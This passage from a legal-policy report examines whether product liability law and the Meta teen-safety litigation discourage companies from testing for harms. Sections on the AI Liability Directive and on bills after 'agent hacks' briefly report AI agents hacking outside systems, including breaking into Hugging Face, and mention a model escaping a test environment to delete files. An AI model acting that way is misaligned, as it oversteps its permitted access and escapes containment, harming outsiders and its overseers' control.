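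Narrower bills have better prospects. In mid-November 2026, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Two pending proposals would require companies to produce information whether or not anyone sues. According to Vinals Musquera and colleagues, the Kids Online Safety Act would require independent audits and annual public reports, and the STOP CSAM Act would require annual reports on what platforms do to protect children.

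## Product liability: the new EU directive and the American proposals

Section 230 no longer protects a company once a court accepts that a harm came from its own product, as the Ninth Circuit did with Snapchat's speed filter. Product liability law then determines what the company owes. Courts usually judge the company by what a competent manufacturer would have known, so in principle it cannot reduce its liability by staying ignorant of a harm.

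### The knowledge of an expert

American product liability law is mostly state law, but many state courts borrow from the restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under its 1998 restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The rule on failure to warn is similar, with a reasonable warning in place of the alternative design. Neither rule requires proof that the company actually knew of the danger. Courts in some states ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, a test under which the manufacturer's knowledge hardly matters.

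Courts judge what a manufacturer should have foreseen by the standard of an expert in its field. The best-known statement of this rule is in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about a Texas worker who had installed asbestos insulation for 33 years. The federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific research and that the law will treat it as knowing what the research shows. The court also recognised a duty to test products in proportion to the danger. It had evidence that none of the companies had ever tested how their insulation affected the people installing it.

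Asbestos researchers had been publishing for decades, so an expert could learn of the harm from their work. A video app's effect on sleep may be visible only in logs that only the company holds, and an expert who read every journal could still be unaware of it. The duty to test matters more for such a harm, because the 1998 restatement charges a seller with knowledge of whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

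### Whether failing to test is a wrong in itself

Most American courts do not accept failure to test as a separate claim. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal judge in Minnesota reasoned that skipping a test cannot by itself injure anyone. A California appeals court rejected a separate duty of long-term testing in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a breast implant case. The claimant would have had to link her injury to the result of a test that nobody had run.

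A failure to test therefore counts only as part of a design or warning claim. The claimant has to prove that a reasonable manufacturer would have run the test, that the test would have revealed the danger, and that the manufacturer would then have changed the product or warned people in time. The jury in the DES case had to judge questions like these. If each of the three points is 75% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only about 42%, although juries usually consider them one at a time.

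Courts have good reason to demand this proof. A company could always have run one more test, and without a causation requirement it might owe damages for skipping one that would have found nothing. But the requirement also rewards ignorance, as Wagner argued. In 1997, the legal scholar Margaret Berger proposed making companies liable for failing to research and disclose their products' risks, even if the victim could not prove that the product causes the disease. Courts have not adopted her proposal.

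In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's highest court refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have discovered the danger. The court pointed out that scientific knowledge depends partly on how much industry spends on research, and that liability for undiscovered dangers would encourage companies to spend more. Two years later, it limited the ruling to the circumstances of that case.

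The causation requirement protects technology companies less than it protected chemical makers. Nobody can go back to 1960 and test a solvent on mice, but an expert who obtains a video app's old logs through discovery can use them to run the study the company never did. The company would be as safe as a manufacturer that ran no animal tests only if it had kept no logs, or had deleted them before it had a duty to preserve them.

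### Software as a product in Europe

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud services. A free app counts if the company supplies it commercially. Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link.

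Under the new EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release and its foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, especially by children. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. If a study finds a danger, the company may therefore have to change the product.

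The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the videos on an app, but it appears to cover the software that selects and autoplays them. Chatbots are harder to classify. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, courts will have to decide whether to treat the answer as a defect in the AI system, as the claimant will argue, or as information, as the developer will.

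The directive also reduces one disadvantage of correcting a known fault. An improved version or an update does not by itself make the earlier version defective, and a recall is relevant evidence but creates no presumption of a defect. The lawyers who warn device makers against redesigning products during a lawsuit may therefore overestimate the risk of finding and correcting a fault.

### The harms that count

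The directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Other laws may cover harms the directive leaves out.

| Example | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
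| A defective chatbot causes a depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes |
| A teenager is tired at school because of autoplay but has no diagnosis | Probably not |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, but there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists |
| An AI agent deletes a firm's customer records | No |
| A hiring model rejects women more often than equally qualified men | No |
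| An AI agent loses a customer's savings on a bad trade | No |
| An app exposes a user's private messages | No |

Money lost by AI agents may become a common complaint. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves the customer to bear an AI agent's losses. The directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but will not make it repay lost money.

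These limits affect what is worth measuring. The directive gives the developer of a hiring model no reason to test for discrimination, so any pressure to do so must come from equality law or from a duty to assess. It also makes the wording of the video app's survey important. Chronic insomnia is in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which the preamble mentions as a guide to what counts as psychological harm. A study that counts diagnosed insomnia could support claims for compensation, so a cautious lawyer might suggest asking teenagers how rested they feel instead, because the answers would be much less useful to a claimant.

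### What test records are worth in a European court

The theoretical case for strict liability assumes that victims can prove their claims. The directive tries to make proof easier, which changes the value of a company's test records.

Article 9 lets a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. A user with insomnia might bring a medical certificate, her phone's record of late-night use and published research on similar apps. This rule hurts a company that has an internal study with a bad result, especially in countries where claimants previously had little chance of seeing such a document.

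Disclosure will still be narrower than American discovery. Courts may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider the protection of trade secrets. Under the preamble in the Council of the European Union's text, courts are to avoid non-specific searches and protect legally privileged material. The preamble leaves to national law how precisely a claimant must describe the evidence, so the obstacle German claimants face may remain.

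The directive's preamble extends disclosure to documents that the company must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, so leaving data unanalysed does not shield it from disclosure. A judge could apparently order the video app to produce a table of viewing hours by age and time of night, even if none existed. Ordering the company to survey its users would go further, because the answers would be new evidence. The rule therefore reduces the advantage of not writing things down more than the advantage of not doing research.

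Article 10 makes it risky to hide records. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The preamble's examples of a broken rule include a product that lacks legally required logging. A company that never ran an optional test has no results to disclose, so none of these provisions penalises it for skipping the test.

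Another presumption could make ignorance less attractive to firms. It applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, for example because she would have to explain how an AI system works internally. The court must then presume the defect or the link if she shows that it is likely. In the earlier invented example, ignorance stopped being profitable once victims could prove 21% of their cases without the firm's study. The presumption could raise the share they can prove above 21%.

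Companies can rebut all of these presumptions, but they need records to do so. Whether a study helps a company depends on the size of the effect it finds. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would have insomnia without the app, and that the app's autoplay feature raises the number to 120. For any one of those 120, the chance that autoplay was responsible is 20 in 120, or about 17%. A study showing this would prove that the feature harms some teenagers, but it would also help the company argue that autoplay probably did not harm the plaintiff. If the number rose from 100 to 250, the chance would be 60% and the study would help the plaintiff. A company that does not know the size of the effect therefore cannot tell in advance whether a study would help or hurt its defense.

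Article 11 gives a company a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. According to the preamble, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, and explicitly not what the company itself knew, so a company that did no research cannot rely on its ignorance. Records of thorough tests that found nothing help a little, because they suggest that the defect was hard to find, but a record of a test that did find it would almost certainly defeat the defence.

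The scientific defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered at any time while the manufacturer controlled the product, including while it could still send updates. A developer whose model seemed safe by the methods of 2026 could lose the defence in 2028 if a new kind of evaluation could have exposed the defect while the developer still controlled the model. The company also cannot argue that the defect arose after release if it came from software under the company's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Both rules give software companies a reason to keep testing after release. However, member states may remove the scientific defence for particular kinds of product, or keep existing laws that do so.

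Time limits may give companies a small incentive to publish studies of harm. A claimant has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A well-publicised study could start that period for many people at once, which a hidden study would not do. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

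### A late start

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Austria is unlikely to meet the deadline. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), consultation on the country's draft law closed on 12 November, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Januschewsky, who builds software, thinks the directive matters more to small firms like his than the EU's AI Act does.

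A directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until national law implements it. Austrian judges will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. For a time, the same defective app could therefore expose its maker to broader claims in one country than in another.

Products that were already on the market remain under the 1985 rules everywhere. This matters less for software than for most physical goods, because the preamble treats a substantial modification as a new release, whether it comes from an update or from an AI system's continued learning. A chatbot released in November 2026 may therefore come under the new rules with its next major update.

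### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned a second law to cover some of the harms that the product directive omits. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 dealt with fault-based claims under national law, which could include claims for discrimination. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to preserve and disclose evidence, in some cases before anyone had sued. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. In some circumstances the court would also have presumed that a proven fault caused the system's harmful output. The directive would have made a developer's tests for bias more useful to claimants and made it harder for a developer to defend a failure to run them.

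The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please President Trump. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook and that parts of it were not yet in force.

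Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI, which would fill a gap. Under Article 11 of the product directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The directive may therefore not cover a model that breaks out of a laboratory's test environment and deletes a stranger's files. This was a practical concern in 2026, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how such incidents revived the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. The existing rule leaves companies with less reason to contain their tests.

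### The AI LEAD Act

The main American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue the developers of AI systems. A claimant could allege careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect, even if it had taken all possible care.

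The bill's definition of "design" includes training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning, so careless testing would be a form of careless design. The developer would be liable for it only if the claimant proved that it caused the harm. In a design claim, she would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In a warning claim, she would instead have to show that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it, given the science of the time. These rules largely follow existing state law, including its use of constructive knowledge.

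The definition describes a design as the "intended or known" characteristics of a product, so a developer might argue that a dangerous ability it never tested for was neither intended nor known. But the definition also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", which should defeat that argument in most cases. A court would have to reconcile the two phrases, and a clearer text would remove any incentive to avoid testing.

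The bill covers more kinds of harm than the European directive, including financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. It would give developers a reason to measure how often an agent loses money or a chatbot falsely accuses people of crimes. The bill does not mention discrimination, but a rejected job applicant could perhaps claim lost wages. It has no equivalent of the European presumption for complex cases, though a court could infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. American claimants would also have full discovery.

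The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier conduct. The law firm summary *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, from Barnes & Thornburg, warns that this could raise due process and fairness concerns. The bill would also expose old test results to claims nobody expected when the developer ran the tests, and a developer cannot go back and run tests it skipped.

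The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* presents the sponsors' argument that AI companies often neglect safety to reach the market quickly. The committee's *Durbin Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that sees no reason to treat AI differently from car brakes or aspirin. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* describes the bill's main benefits as a clear route to compensation and an incentive to design carefully from the start.

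Opponents mostly object to the cost. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The two sides disagree mainly about whether lawsuits would lead companies to make better products or fewer of them. Galasso and Luo found some evidence of both effects among medical device makers. Neither side's main argument addresses the possibility that broader liability would discourage testing. The bill's use of constructive knowledge and strict liability limits that risk, but testing would still create evidence that claimants could use.

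The bill has made little progress. PolicyRisk's legislation-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time.

### Bills after the agent hacks

After AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked outside systems, members of Congress proposed narrower liability rules. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley had announced that his bill would hold firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

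A recklessness standard gives developers a worse incentive to test than the AI LEAD Act would. Recklessness usually means disregarding a serious risk that the defendant knew about or that was obvious from the facts it knew. If a developer's tests show an agent trying to break into other computers and the developer releases it anyway, the test log is the best evidence of recklessness. A developer that never ran the test has a better defence, unless skipping it was reckless. At a Senate hearing on the hacks, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers instead. He also worried that laws requiring proof of intent, written with human offenders in mind, might not work against AI companies.

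Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. Still, some proposals from both parties would base liability on what developers should have foreseen. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. In October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

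Senators have also discussed a duty of care that would not depend on lawsuits. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer without test records would have trouble meeting such a demand, though the lack of records might help it in a lawsuit.

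Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They are preparing bills on AI liability and on independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). If the testing bill passed, developers could no longer avoid creating evidence by skipping tests. Any such bill would still need President Trump's signature, and he has urged Congress to hold back on regulation.

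## The social media trials and Meta's internal research

In the summer of 2021, Meta asked Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience, from app crashes to bullying and unwanted sexual advances. It kept the results internal, and its public reports instead measured the share of views that went to posts breaking its rules. State attorneys general later obtained the survey and used it in lawsuits against Meta. The company lost two jury trials in March 2026 and settled with nearly every American state that August. This litigation provides more material than any other for judging whether lawsuits punish a company for investigating harm.

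### Two measures of bad experiences

Meta publishes its prevalence figures in a quarterly Community Standards Enforcement Report. In a 2023 lawsuit (*Civil Enforcement Complaint*), Tennessee's attorney general compared the figures for the third quarter of 2021 with Meta's internal survey.

| Problem on Instagram | Published share of views that broke the rules | Users who reported it in the past seven days | Users aged 13 to 15 who did |
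|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing someone bully another user | 0.05% to 0.06%, for all bullying and harassment | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Being bullied | Same figure | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| Receiving unwanted advances | Same figure | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| Seeing self-harm content | Less than 0.05%, for suicide and self-injury | 6.7% | 8.4% |

Meta called the survey BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* reports that Meta surveyed almost 240,000 people. According to a slide deck that later became a court exhibit (Meta, 2024), each person in a random sample answered questions about five of the 22 problems, saying whether they had ever experienced each one and whether it had happened in the last seven days. Those who had a recent problem then answered further questions, such as where on Instagram it had happened and whether they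 had felt supported.

Younger people generally reported more problems. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to say that someone had bullied them (14.4% against 8.6%).

An older internal survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, focused on things Meta's rules prohibit, and its results were also far higher than the published figures. Business Insider reported that Meta put hate speech at 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views for July to September 2020. According to Social Media Today, an average of 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said in the survey that they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

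### Why the numbers are so far apart

Part of the gap arises because prevalence counts views, while the surveys count people, who each see hundreds of posts a week. Suppose a teenager looks at 100 posts a day on an app where 0.05% of views are of bullying. If bullying posts appear at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a week's 700 views is 1 − 0.9995⁷⁰⁰, or about 30%. A prevalence of 0.05% and a survey result of 28.3% could therefore come from the same feed. On the same assumptions, a self-harm prevalence of one view in 10,000, well below the ceiling Meta published, would be enough to reach about 7% of users in a week.

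The figure of 100 posts is hypothetical, and users do not encounter bullying at random. Some probably see a great deal of it, so at a given prevalence, fewer people will see any bullying than this calculation suggests.

The definitions also differ. BEEF asked whether users had seen someone insult, disrespect, threaten or exclude another person, and a cruel joke about a classmate's haircut can fit that description without breaking any of Meta's rules. Tennessee alleges that most bullying on Instagram doesn't break them. Meta also found that 68.6% of people who had received unwanted sexual advances received them in private messages, which a count of post views would probably miss.

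Surveys have their own errors. People may not remember whether something happened six days ago or ten, and they disagree about what counts as bullying. In BEEF, 51.6% of users reported at least one problem in the past week, but Instagram did not necessarily harm half of its users, since the problems included seeing too many ads. But each person was asked about only five of the 22 problems, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 was probably higher.

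Tennessee emphasises that BEEF had a control group, which Meta used to determine causality. But the control group also used Instagram, only without recent changes by the teams working on well-being. The comparison could therefore show whether those changes had helped, but not whether Instagram makes teenagers unhappy. Users who had the changes reported seeing fewer disturbing violent images and worrying more about their data.

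Advertisers can use prevalence to judge roughly how often an ad might appear near a post that breaks the rules. Parents are more likely to want to know how many teenagers encounter bullying in a normal week. Meta had also estimated that number, but it published only prevalence.

### How an accurate figure can deceive

Tennessee's consumer protection law, as its attorney general describes it, forbids statements and omissions that tend to mislead a reasonable consumer. On this theory, Meta broke the law by giving the public an impression that conflicted with its own research. Even accurate prevalence figures could be deceptive if they led parents to believe that their children would hardly ever see bullying. Tennessee argues that Meta wanted people to draw that conclusion, and quotes an instruction to employees to call prevalence "the most important measure of a healthy online community."

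The theory also helps the states get around Section 230, because Meta wrote the reports itself. According to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026), the states based their case on Meta's product design, business practices and alleged misrepresentations, not on what users posted.

The states' main witness on what Meta's leaders knew is Arturo Béjar, a former director of engineering who later returned as a contractor. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about a "critical gap" in how the company approached harm. He proposed relying less on prevalence and more on surveys like BEEF. Zuckerberg did not reply. Béjar later testified that he believed Meta's leaders focused on prevalence because it gave a distorted picture of safety. The email is good evidence that executives had heard the criticism, but his testimony about their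 motives is weaker evidence because he was inferring them.

Since 2018 Meta had offered a tool that told people how much time they spent on its apps. Tennessee also alleges that Meta kept showing users the tool's figures after employees had realised, by March 2020, that they were wrong. One employee warned that every day the figures stayed up was "a legal liability." Instagram's head of policy wanted to keep the tool because it was the company's "biggest proof point" on addiction.

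The effect of the deception theory on research depends on whether the claim concerns a statement or an omission. If the company behind the video app finds that autoplay makes teenagers sleep less and says nothing in public about sleep, it has made no false statement. If it then advertises the app as harmless at bedtime, the study proves the advertisement false. The company could protect itself by dropping the advertisement without dropping the study. Skipping the study would not make the advertisement legally safe, because many consumer protection laws forbid misleading statements regardless of what the company knew, although knowledge often increases the penalty.

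But Tennessee also alleges that Meta deceived people by failing to disclose its research at all. Under that theory, a company may have to disclose a bad result, much as firms must in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where mandatory disclosure led them to do fewer studies.

Tennessee joined the August settlement, in which Meta denied any wrongdoing, so a jury will probably never decide whether these particular allegations are true.

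### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by failing to protect children from sexual predators and misleading the public about safety. It ordered the company to pay $375 million. The state had evidence from both inside and outside the company. Its investigators had created a profile of a fictitious 13-year-old girl, which soon attracted images and solicitations from child abusers. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) adds that Béjar and the computer scientist Damon McCoy were key witnesses, and that the trial included references to an independent study of Instagram they had worked on.

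Meta's internal records strengthened the case against it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026), by a lawyer and a privacy consultant, describes evidence of a policy under which Meta banned an account only after 16 reports of predatory behaviour. It also mentions a 2020 internal report, "Child Safety State of Play", that listed weaknesses in Instagram's protections for children.

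In August a judge ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people in New Mexico. Together with the verdict, this comes to $942 million.

On 25 March, the Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman after finding that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their products defectively and failed to warn users that the products were addictive. TikTok and Snapchat had already settled with her. In Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear*, the law professor Glenn Cohen predicted that Meta and Google would appeal and would almost certainly argue that Section 230 protected them.

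Cohen pointed out that this was the first of thousands of cases. If all of the roughly 2,400 federal suits ended in awards of the same size, the total would be $14.4 billion. That is probably too high, because Cohen also thought the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen an unusually strong case to try first.

### The settlement with the states

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026, a week after the Ninth Circuit refused to let the company stop the case with an early appeal over Section 230. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had started to defend the company's record on child safety when the parties settled on 26 August. The judge approved the settlement the same day.

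Fifty-two attorneys general joined the settlement, including those of Washington, D.C., and several territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion over ten years, of which about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta's figure is $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas. Even the maximum would cost the company less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. The agreement also limits teenagers to two hours a day by default and blocks the apps between midnight and 6 a.m.

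It is hard to estimate how much of this bill resulted from Meta's own research. EPIC reports that the states relied heavily on internal research and communications obtained through discovery. Without BEEF, Tennessee could not make its comparison with the prevalence figures. But New Mexico could still have used its undercover profile, and YouTube lost in Los Angeles even though it had never had a research leak like Meta's.

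Some of the most damaging evidence against Meta concerns how it responded to research on harm. In 2018 it commissioned a psychologist at Duke University to review research on apps that let people alter their selfies. She concluded that the risks far outweighed the benefits. Meta still introduced filters that imitated cosmetic surgery, then temporarily banned them in 2019 after criticism in the press. Its staff consulted nearly 20 outside experts and academics, who almost unanimously considered the filters harmful, and the staff recommended a permanent ban. In 2020 Zuckerberg lifted the ban, which he considered "paternalistic." Tennessee used records of these events to accuse Meta of knowingly hiding a danger.

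Meta would have had a much better record to show a jury if it had followed the experts' advice, and a better one even if it had never asked them. Under these lawsuits, a company therefore benefits from investigating harms only if it is prepared to act on what it finds, as the analysis of negligence predicted. The 2026 settlement now requires Meta to keep teenagers from using such filters.

### What Meta must now measure

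The settlement makes Meta produce information that no earlier American law required of it. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw and aggregated data, and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns directly to the states. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

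The settlement requires Meta to measure how often it mistakes teenagers for adults, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). If Meta uses a commercial method of checking age, it has a year to reduce that error rate to 3% for 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% for 16- and 17-year-olds. It must also interrupt teenagers with prompts after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and give the auditor data on how well the prompts work for heavy users. Under the settlement, Meta is presumed to have complied with this part only if it documents its assessment of the prompts and its reasons for changing them or leaving them alone. This gives the company a reason to keep records that a lawyer worried about discovery might advise against.

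The public may see little of this. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Confidentiality could make Meta's staff more candid with the auditor, but it also preserves the gap between private findings and public knowledge that the states had complained about. The settlement does limit Meta's public claims through an injunction that, according to the California Attorney General, forbids further false, misleading or deceptive statements about Meta's safety features.

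Individuals and school districts can still sue, and they may be able to get the audit reports in discovery even if the public never sees them. Meta's lawyers will probably write to the auditor with that possibility in mind.

The settlement also creates an independent foundation for research on teenagers' well-being. Meta (2026) promises to share data from consenting users with the foundation. This would let outsiders study harms that only the company's logs can reveal, such as lost sleep, but relying on consent could bias the results. Suppose that 10% of teenagers lose sleep because of the app, and that these teenagers agree to share their data half as often as others do. The foundation would find the problem in only about 5% of its sample. Paying participants or recruiting them through schools might reduce the bias, and researchers could compare the volunteers with anonymous totals for all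 users if Meta provided them.

Meta says it will also regularly evaluate how often teenagers encounter potentially harmful experiences. That sounds more like the BEEF survey than the prevalence metric, but Meta did not promise in its announcement to publish the results. Béjar argues that the level of harm "must be independently measured" and should reflect what young people experience.

### Research before the lawsuits

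If lawsuits discourage research, we would expect Meta to have done less of it, or recorded less, as the legal threat grew. The threat became serious in late 2021. That November, the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple states investigating Instagram over efforts to get children active* (2021) reported that a group of states had opened an investigation. Families began to sue in 2022, and the states followed in October 2023.

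Meta had refused to pay for more research well before that. In March 2019, one of its research directors told Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, that the average effect of Meta's platforms on people's well-being was "slightly negative." The director recommended spending more on research and product changes. Another executive repeated the warning to Zuckerberg, Sandberg and Mosseri in April, adding that without more money the research would continue "at a slower pace." According to Tennessee's complaint, the company declined to provide the money within days. In the messages that Tennessee quotes, no one gives fear of lawsuits as the reason. At the time, most lawyers would have expected Section 230 to block claims of this kind, so the refusal probably had more to do with budgets and priorities.

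Meta continued its research, however, and carried out BEEF, an ambitious project, two years later. In October 2021 Meta's vice-president of product management wrote that the company had made "a lot of progress on research" but had received no new well-being funding for 2022. The complaint was that Meta did not change its products in response to its findings, whereas a company trying to stay ignorant would have cut the research first.

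The strongest example of a study that Meta stopped is Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment with the survey company Nielsen in which people gave up Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to a court filing by school districts that became public in November 2025, Meta then ended the project and told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the results. Some employees defended the findings, and one compared keeping them quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

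Both explanations are plausible. Participants in such an experiment know that they have left Facebook, and those who have heard that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But almost every study of quitting social media has this problem, and a company could address it by running a larger or better study. Meta cooperated with academics on a similar experiment before the 2020 US election. The experiment found a small improvement in the mood of people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the academics published the results in 2025. Meta was therefore willing to allow some research of this kind. The Mercury dispute shows that Meta abandoned a project after a bad result, but not that fear of liability was the reason.

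### Leaks, job cuts and lawyers

Meta's handling of research changed most clearly in August 2021, when the company learned that the *Wall Street Journal* was about to report on its findings about Instagram and teenage girls. A former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied thousands of internal documents. On 27 August, Meta began "locking down access" to its more sensitive work on mental health. By the end of September, an employee wrote that only a secret group of 66 people could see the BEEF results, "to avoid leaks."

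In October 2021, Meta also began requiring its communications team to review findings before researchers could share them, even inside the company. The team objected when a researcher applied results from the BEEF survey to users in general, instead of only to the people who had answered. BEEF had used a random sample so that Meta could draw wider conclusions. The objection may have been ordinary scientific caution, since a survey may not represent everyone, but the researcher suspected that the company wanted to make inconvenient results easier to dismiss. A colleague called the arrangement "a huge moral hazard."

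These changes came before the states announced their investigation and more than four years before the verdicts, and employees attributed them to leaks in their messages. The changes are therefore poor evidence that lawsuits reduced research, although the leaks and the legal risk are hard to separate completely. The newspaper reports led to the states' investigation, and an executive who feared another leak in 2021 would also have feared what regulators might do with it. The restrictions mostly limited who could read the research and how staff described it, and Tennessee's account does not show that Meta ran fewer surveys.

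Evidence that lawyers shaped the research itself comes mainly from Meta's virtual-reality business. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents that they said showed that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. According to the documents, about six weeks after the Haugen leak, Meta proposed ways to reduce the risk of studying sensitive subjects. Researchers could involve lawyers so that privilege would protect their communications, or write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal." Lawyers who manage data breaches have given investigators similar advice.

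Two of the former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn had described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He alleged that his manager had ordered the recording and written notes deleted. Savage told the senators that Meta avoided finding out how many children under 13 used its headsets because it would then have had to remove those children.

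Savage's claim fits the theory well, because the US children's privacy law applies to a general-audience service once it has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Hers is one of the few accounts from inside a technology company that connect a decision not to look with a law that depends on what the company knows. But it is a former employee's recollection, and she could not have known every reason her superiors had.

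Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they relied on documents chosen to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and well-being. On the German interview, it pointed out that privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those laws could justify deleting details about the younger brother, but they would not prevent a researcher from recording, without names, that a child had encountered such a danger.

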